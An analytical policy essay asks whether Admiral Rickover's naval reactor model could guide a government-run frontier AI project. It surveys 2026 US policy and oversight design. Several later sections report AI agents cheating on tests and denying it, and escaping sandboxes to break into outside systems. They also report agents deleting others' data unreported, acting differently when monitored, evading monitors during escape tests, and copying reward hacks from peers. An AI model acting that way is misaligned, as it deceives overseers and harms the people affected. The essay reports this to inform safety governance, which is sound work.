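INPO is also evidence against Rickover's claim that his program had to be copied whole. It has no single director in charge of everything, relies on simulators, and works alongside a separate regulator. Perhaps his claim holds for people who want one quick procedure, like the admiral with the faulty ships, but not for those prepared to spend twenty years on the work.

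All of this rests on very few cases, so it is easy to find something the successes share and call it the cause. Rickover ran one of the two successes himself, and the other happened while regulation, technology and the electricity business were all changing. The failures are a little more informative, because they show that a naval veteran, a good report or an office in the same department is not enough to reproduce the culture.

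## Who proposes a state-run frontier AI project, and on what model?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States private companies build these systems, and people who want the government to have more control over them disagree about how much it should have:

| Arrangement | What the government does | Who owns the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Sets conditions and can refuse permission | Competing companies |
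| Direction of private laboratories | Influences what companies build and who may use it, through contracts, inspectors or export controls | Competing companies |
| One national project | Pays for a single effort and decides what it builds | The government, or a venture it controls |

Naval Reactors combines the last two, since the government owns the reactors and laboratories but private companies run the laboratories and build the ships. A state AI project could do the same without making its researchers civil servants.

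### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright's department runs Naval Reactors jointly with the Navy, but he chose the atomic bomb project as his comparison.

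Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much longer case in Situational Awareness' *The Project*. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of AGI project, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. He gave several reasons, of which three matter most here:

- **Security.** A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing them. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centers.
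- **Command.** AI much smarter than people could be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks elected governments should control it, as they control armies, and not chief executives.
- **Safety.** Companies that compete with each other may all be afraid to slow down. Suppose tests of a new model give worrying but ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would help to settle them. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow to handle such a choice.

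The strongest argument for a state-run project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report's conclusion that companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state without the government's help. But the government could guard the data centers without running the research.

The safety argument is weaker, because a single project would have no American rivals but would still have Chinese ones, and Aschenbrenner wants it to beat them. Its leader would have to weigh any delay for safety against the risk of falling behind, much as the director of Naval Reactors must weigh a repair against a sailing date. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He says he is mainly predicting what will happen, and that it may not go well.

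### Control without ownership

Other analysts expect "soft nationalization," in which the government tightens its control step by step and takes over whole companies only as a last resort. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would be difficult to take over because each is worth more than a trillion dollars and its AI work is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Officials also tend to believe that competition keeps America ahead.

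The government has many milder options. It could station permanent liaisons inside the laboratories, as the NRC stations inspectors at power plants. It could also require approval for large training runs, appoint company board members, or decide who may buy a model.

This forecast is similar to Aschenbrenner's. He doesn't expect literal nationalization either, and compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether the leading laboratories will merge. If they stay separate, government direction will not by itself stop them from racing each other.

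The main legal tool for going further is probably the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts that the national defense requires. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act might also let the government take so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

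### A national project designed for safety

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it does. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended. It should stay willing to give up the race if the evidence looks bad, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. The proposal has seven safety features:

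1. **Escalation of information.** Technical teams must report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, and have protected ways to dissent.
2. **Pauses.** Both technical staff and leaders can stop work in an emergency. At set checkpoints, development continues only if the team can make a positive case that it is safe.
3. **A board with binding authority.** Congress gives technical experts the legal power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model.
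4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** A team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries and prepares for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempt to seize power from inside the project.
6. **Verification research.** Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to any agreement that limits AI.
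7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have when they do the project's research.

Under the reporting rules, teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore lead to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. A dangerous ability that appeared between rounds could go unnoticed for much longer under Google DeepMind's rules.

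For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Some of these ideas resemble Naval Reactors' methods. An engineer there can force a dispute up to the admiral by refusing to sign, and Hastings-Woodhouse likewise wants a dissent channel where objections must be resolved, not just recorded. A representative would speak for the objector, so the objector could stay anonymous. The board is quite different, because nobody at Naval Reactors can overrule the director on safety.

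### The case against a secret project

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret military project would make the public lose trust in AI and might lose the race anyway. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They use nuclear power as an example. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it still lost public support, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

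They argue that a contest to build ever larger data centers and power plants would suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They think AGI will be more like electricity than a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and that the country that uses it most widely will gain most.

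They would prefer a project like the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. At its height, Apollo cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4 percent of national income a year, which would be $100 billion today. Their version would fund safety research, energy, education and civilian applications.

The nuclear Navy is a partial counterexample to their argument about trust. It is military and secretive, yet its ships are welcome in many foreign ports. But GAO found in 1991 that the Navy's secrecy also caused mistrust. And most people never have to use a naval reactor, while AI companies need people to trust their products enough to use them every day.

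Chessen and Martell's disagreement with Aschenbrenner depends mostly on what AGI turns out to be. Their plan to spread the technology widely would be reckless if a lead of a few months could decide a war. But if AGI is useful mainly because millions of people apply it to ordinary work, restricting access to it would waste most of its value.

Gibbons raises a different objection, to concentrated power. Most Americans are uncomfortable that a president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons sees a similar danger in letting the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful models. A national project would not remove this danger if one official made those decisions.

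Supporters of free markets oppose even milder forms of control. Adam Thierer writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, though reactors were also a new technology, and the government has controlled them closely from the start.

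### How much control the government has now

As of December 2026 the United States has no national AI project, and private companies still own the leading models. But the government has gained a good deal of influence over who may use them.

Early in the year, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, which summarizes reports from Fortune and The New Stack. Around the same time, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to refuse to let anyone use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

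Days after the threat, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." He added that this did not look very likely and that he wanted a close partnership with governments instead. His remark is weak evidence that the industry would welcome a takeover. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said no when asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to hand an AGI to the Defense Department.

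In May the military announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their existing models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models."
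- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government may choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for the companies, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

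Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and a June 6 security memorandum as a shift to a more "custodial" stance. Trump also seemed open to partial public ownership of AI companies that week, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

Less than two weeks after the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. Two days after Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public, the head of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. According to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls that forced it to do so. Anthropic released a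 newer version of Fable in November.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Altman told his staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the norm, NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported. OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic.

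In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations got early access to new models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. It also reported a White House official's denial that the administration approved releases. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That request may have made sense for security, but it would also delay an outside check on the models.

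The newest steps rely on the companies to police themselves. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI) (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to test them, and form board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text leaves open that these steps could become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

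On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI, a much narrower role than designing or running a model.

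The government's position in December 2026 is therefore closest to directing private laboratories. It has intervened mainly in the release of finished models, whereas Naval Reactors controls a reactor from the first design onward.

### Who wants an AI Rickover?

Most proposals for a state-run frontier AI project use the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a model. The clearest call to copy Rickover is *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, a War on the Rocks article by two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez. They wrote it while the Pentagon was setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and they wanted the Navy to build AI weapons, not AGI. They expected private companies to stay ahead in AI research.

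They complained that the Navy's AI projects were small, slow and losing to older programs in the competition for funding. Rickover had gone from a formal requirement to a working nuclear submarine in less than eight years. They therefore wanted one officer, answerable to the Chief of Naval Operations, to have authority over the AI program's structure, training and staff. An agreement with the Joint Center would give this officer a second source of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission had given Rickover.

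To improve safety, McLemore and Jimenez want accountable military officers, rather than contractors, to oversee AI weapons. Sailors would learn the theory of AI before training on a particular system, much as reactor operators do, and would learn not to trust algorithms blindly. But McLemore and Jimenez would give operators more freedom than Rickover did, because switching off a malfunctioning weapon may not be the safest choice during a battle. They also describe the naval reactor program's record as free of any "radiological incident," a stronger claim than the program itself makes.

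Yang, a former AI adviser at the Department of Energy, uses Rickover to show how a government can build things, though he is thinking more of shipyards and mineral processing than of AI. One example is the zirconium for Rickover's fuel cladding. The Atomic Energy Commission first left production to private bidders, who failed to scale it up. After a year's delay, Rickover got permission for the Bettis laboratory to make the metal, and he invited bids again only once the process worked. Yang also admires the way Rickover held posts in both the Commission and the Navy, because if one refused him something, he could say the other needed it.

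Clare's 2026 article on weapons buying also presents Rickover as a cure for delay. All three articles are mainly about getting new technology built and into use, and only McLemore and Jimenez discuss safety at length. Three articles are too few to prove a general pattern, but the emphasis is understandable, because it is much easier to tell a story about Nautilus going to sea on time than about thousands of small faults that engineers found and fixed.

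## Which parts of the naval model would work for frontier AI?

Congress could give a state AI project a director, reporting rules and resident inspectors like those of Naval Reactors. It could not give the project a technology as well understood as a pressurized water reactor. Some parts of the naval model would therefore be much easier to copy than others:

| Part of the naval model | What it depends on | Would an AI project have it? |
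|---|---|---|
| One accountable director with a long term | A law, and a director who understands the technology | Yes, but the director's knowledge would age quickly |
| Written dissent and concurrence | Decisions slow enough for people to review | Only for major decisions |
| Government staff who can judge the work | Experts willing to work for the government | Partly |
| Resident overseers | Work they can observe and have the power to stop | Yes, mainly through logs |
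| Reports of small faults | Someone who notices and records them | Yes, if the reports don't depend on AI agents' honesty |
| A machine that steadies itself | Well-understood physics | No |
| Designs that change slowly | Time between one design and the next | No |
| A safe way to shut down | Control of the whole machine | Only while the project controls every copy of the model |
| Inspection | An object that doesn't react to being inspected | Less and less |

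### The parts that would mostly carry over

An eight-year term suits reactors because a badly designed pipe may take ten years to crack. Mistakes in AI show up much sooner, but a long term would still make it harder for an impatient superior to replace a director who delayed a model. The drawback is that AI changes quickly, and a director whose eight years ended today would have started four years before ChatGPT came out.

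Written dissent needs little more than a rule and a director who takes objections seriously. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of industrial disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, and want organizations to reward "curmudgeons," people who are extremely critical by temperament. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broader legal protection for whistleblowers, which could cover anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

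Concurrence is harder to copy, because it requires a person to sign for each change and AI agents now do much of the work. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Nobody could read all of that closely enough to take responsibility for it. But OpenAI also says, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that people at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An AI project could require signatures for those decisions.

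The Navy does something similar before it first starts a new reactor. A headquarters team examines the crew, and then the director personally gives permission. A group from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and Naval Reactors must also agree unanimously on how to test the plant, and NASA reported that any member could stop an unsafe operation. The equivalent group for a large training run might include the engineers running it, safety researchers, security staff and a government representative.

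Governments have begun to hire people who could fill that last role. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and staff at NIST, the US standards agency, have checked cases of AI agents cheating in tests. But AISI has only expertise, not authority, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A state project would need experts who could also reject work, and it would have to compete for them with companies that presumably pay far more.

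A resident overseer at a shipyard can watch a welder for two hours. At an AI laboratory, the overseer would mostly read logs and test results and would need full access to them. The power to stop work would carry over more directly. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by October it could resume most of the work.

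This is much like what Naval Reactors would expect after an incident. But unlike AISI, which was stopping its own tests, a resident overseer would have to stop someone else's, perhaps while a rival country was catching up.

### Sorting AI faults by severity

Naval Reactors divides faults into deficiencies, near misses and incidents. AI faults from 2026 fit the same levels fairly well:

| Level | Example | Response on the naval model |
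|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | In a test, an agent told to free up space deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is using, and does not report it | The team running the agent finds the cause |
| Near miss | An agent faces a test that a setup mistake has made impossible. It runs code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' systems and sets off an alarm, but does no damage | Managers hold a formal review |
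| Incident | OpenAI agents escape from a test environment and break into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a test | The director receives a report |
| The tip of the triangle | An AI system that nobody can shut down | |

Faisal (2026) reports the deleted file in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, AISI reports the impossible test, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports the break-in. AISI's August case also counts as an incident, because it affected real people. Its agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The deleted file counts only as a deficiency because it happened in a test. If an agent had deleted a real team's work, the case would belong in a more serious category.

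The number of deficiencies could be a problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Suppose a project's agents did 10,000 tasks a day and cheated as often as they do in those tests. Suppose also that each case needed a critique like the Navy's, taking three people an hour:

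| Model | Runs with cheating | Cases a day | Full-time staff for critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 | About 150 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 | 300 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1,860 | About 700 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 | About 2,400 |

With Gemini 4 Neon, the critiques would occupy 300 people full time, the number of engineers at Naval Reactors headquarters in 2003. Even GPT-6.2 Astra would produce 12,000 cases in five months, about as many as the reports the Navy's nine prototype reactors produced in 247 reactor-years. Agents may cheat less in everyday work than in scenarios designed to catch them, but a large project might run far more than 10,000 tasks a day. Such a project would probably have to let software sort the deficiencies, while people check a random sample and review every near miss and incident.

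Reports from users also form a rough triangle. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. It rates 2,841 of them negligible or minor, 618 significant and 121 severe, which is about 23 negligible or minor complaints for every severe one. Nobody has verified these complaints, and an AI system sorted them. People are also more likely to post about a lost database than a harmless oddity, so the real triangle is surely much wider at the base.

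Counting small faults is most useful if they have the same causes as large ones. There is some evidence that AI faults do. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley (2026) reports the same view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article on Gray Swan's results.

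The Navy's reporting system also relies on sailors to admit mistakes, and AI agents often don't admit theirs. When AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Logs are a better source than an agent's own account. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the testing organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

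Naval Reactors also sends fault reports around the program so that others can look for the same fault. Among AI agents, such reports could spread the fault instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A project should therefore send its fault reports to people and keep its agents from reading them.

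### What reactors have and AI lacks

Engineers can calculate how well a naval reactor will stabilize itself before they build it. AI developers have no comparable calculation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even the link between a model's training compute and its performance is poorly understood, and that new abilities can surprise its developers. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist calls AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown.

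Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too alien for established safety methods. They say people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act for organizational and economic reasons, and that AI companies have many of the same weaknesses. This is persuasive about organizations, but even a well-run AI project would have no law of physics to slow its models down, as a naval reactor does.

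Layers of protection could partly make up for this. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants AI companies to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. But layers help much less if they share a weakness. Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, and models with similar training may have the same blind spots, just as two pumps may both fail if their bearings came from the same bad batch.

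AI designs also change too fast for the Navy's cautious approach. Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs in about 50 years, or roughly one every two years. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the nine days from November 10 to 18, 2026. Some of these models are closely related, but the pace is still far faster than the Navy's.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They were much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Even so, a rule written in March about what agents may do unsupervised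 could be out of date by October.

AI does have one advantage over reactors, because developers can collect experience with a model very quickly. A model doing 10,000 tasks a day would complete 300,000 in a month. If none had gone seriously wrong, the calculation used earlier for reactors would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/300,000, or one in 100,000 tasks. But at that rate the project could still have a serious failure every ten days on average. The calculation also assumes that the next month's tasks will be like the last month's, and a new model or a new job could immediately make that false.

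An AI model is easier to shut down than a reactor in one respect. A reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown, but a model stops completely when its operators switch off the only computers that hold it. Switching those off is not enough if a thief has a copy or an AI agent has set one up elsewhere. METR's collection suggests that agents could not yet keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. Shutting down a model also does more harm once people depend on it, as a submarine's crew depends on its reactor.

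A project would therefore have good reason to keep its models in a few guarded places and to practice shutting them down. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants teams to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. Early reports would give people some of the response time that the Navy gets from its reactors' safety margins.

### Inspecting something that can react

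Unlike a weld, an AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Suspecting a test does not prove that a model changes its behavior. But according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are monitored.

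Monitors look at an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. The written reasoning is becoming less reliable because models can do more without it. Ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous record was for problems that would take about six minutes.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI ran the test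 with the model's safeguards off, so the figures measure what the model can do rather than what it usually does.

The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

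Inspecting an AI system is therefore more like examining a submarine's crew than testing a weld, and people can cheat, as the instructors at Charleston did. Some of the remedies for cheating are similar. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Testers could also compare a model's behavior in tests with logs of its ordinary work, much as investigators caught the Tacoma foundry by comparing its certificates with its internal records.

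### Should safety have its own veto?

Naval Reactors does not give its safety section a veto, so that engineers do not leave safety to someone else. The same argument applies to AI. The people who train a model know it best, and an outside safety office would struggle to keep up with them.

The case for a separate veto is that the people building a model will be under pressure to finish it. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new system on its 737 MAX, which then had a series of fatal accidents. They recommend senior positions dedicated to safety. A new AI project would also lack the long-serving engineers and the machines that tolerate mistakes, which probably let Naval Reactors work without a separate veto.

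A veto is therefore better for steps that are hard to undo, such as starting a much larger training run, giving agents more freedom or releasing a model. The teams could keep responsibility for everyday safety. This arrangement would resemble SUBSAFE, in which engineers outside the program manager's control decide whether to waive a requirement. Whoever holds the veto would need the staff and computing power to test a model independently, or they would have to rely on what its builders told them.

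### Secrecy or outside review?

A secret project would have a serious reason to regulate itself. Every outside reviewer might leak its methods or help someone steal a model, and few outsiders have both a security clearance and the right expertise. Naval Reactors has also set its own safety standards for decades without an accident.

Secrecy would make an AI project's safety record much harder to believe than the Navy's. Outsiders can test a harbor for radioactivity, and the Navy would find it hard to keep a damaged core secret. But a failure in a guarded data center might leave no trace outside it, and perhaps only a few hundred people would know about it.

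*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND report, compares four ways of getting AI companies to protect their systems. It rates legally enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. It rates self-regulation as the lightest burden and the least effective. The report covers protection against theft and misuse at private companies, so its findings apply only partly to a state project. Such a project would be part of the government, and a regulator would add little if it answered to the project's own leaders.

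A small panel of reviewers with security clearances would be a reasonable compromise. The NRC already reviews naval reactor designs this way, but it has no power to reject them. The panel for an AI project should have that power, because AI developers know much less about their models than naval engineers know about their reactors.

### One project or two?

The Bettis and Knolls laboratories review each other's reactor designs, and two AI laboratories could review each other's models. For example, one could try to make the other's model misbehave or look for signs of deception. The two AI laboratories could also try different approaches to safety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, since nobody yet knows which will work.

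Two laboratories would also have to share scarce experts and computing power, and the government would have to guard two sites. The laboratories might race each other. Bettis and Knolls have little reason to race, because Naval Reactors decides which of them leads each design and their contracts pay no bonus for speed. An AI project with two laboratories would need similar terms.

The office in charge of the laboratories could become too powerful, however many laboratories there were. A highly capable AI might help its controller spy on opponents or break into their computers, whereas a reactor could not help Rickover keep the power over the Navy that Lehman complained about.

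Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes this danger for armies. An illegal order now has to pass through officers and soldiers who may refuse it. If AI systems replaced them, one hacker, plotter or faulty system could compromise a large part of the force. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, such as proving that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one part of the system can affect, and requiring more than one party to approve its use. Commanders have good reason to accept the first two because they protect the commanders' own control, but they often resist needing someone else's approval.

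Rickover had great power, but he needed thousands of people to carry out his orders, and any of them could object. A project that relied on AI agents would need far fewer people. This difference is probably the best reason not to copy the naval director's job unchanged. Congress could require an official outside the project to approve its most dangerous steps. Congress would be wise to do this at the start, since a powerful director is unlikely to ask for such a limit later.

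### Can a project install a safety culture?

Computer scientists were drawing on high-reliability research well before the current AI race. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in risky work, people and AI should together form a high-reliability organization, which treats a lack of failures as a sign that it isn't looking hard enough. He argued that organizations that cannot work this way should not use AI for such work.

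His example was face recognition. At 15 public events in South Wales, police caught 234 wanted people but also had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Police should not put the same system in body cameras, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed cannot check an alarm before acting on it, as officers at an event can.

Dietterich also suggested that AI systems should watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and have the power to halt operations. That idea is less attractive now that testers have caught agents cheating and refusing to admit it.

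Kroll and colleagues are more doubtful that an organization can add safety one practice at a time. They think safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and that isolated practices can become symbolic. An AI laboratory could have a dissent form that nobody dares to use, or a fault log that contains only trivial faults. Rickover said much the same about his own program. The civilian nuclear industry is the best counterexample, but it took about twenty years to improve.

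An AI project might not have that long, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months. Kroll and colleagues also consider constant rushing a hazard in itself, and a project founded to beat China would be rushed from the start. It should therefore begin with protections that work even if its culture is poor, such as logs that agents cannot edit, strict limits on what agents can access, and overseers who can stop work immediately. It could also hire people from the nuclear Navy and other dangerous industries, though their experience alone would not be enough.
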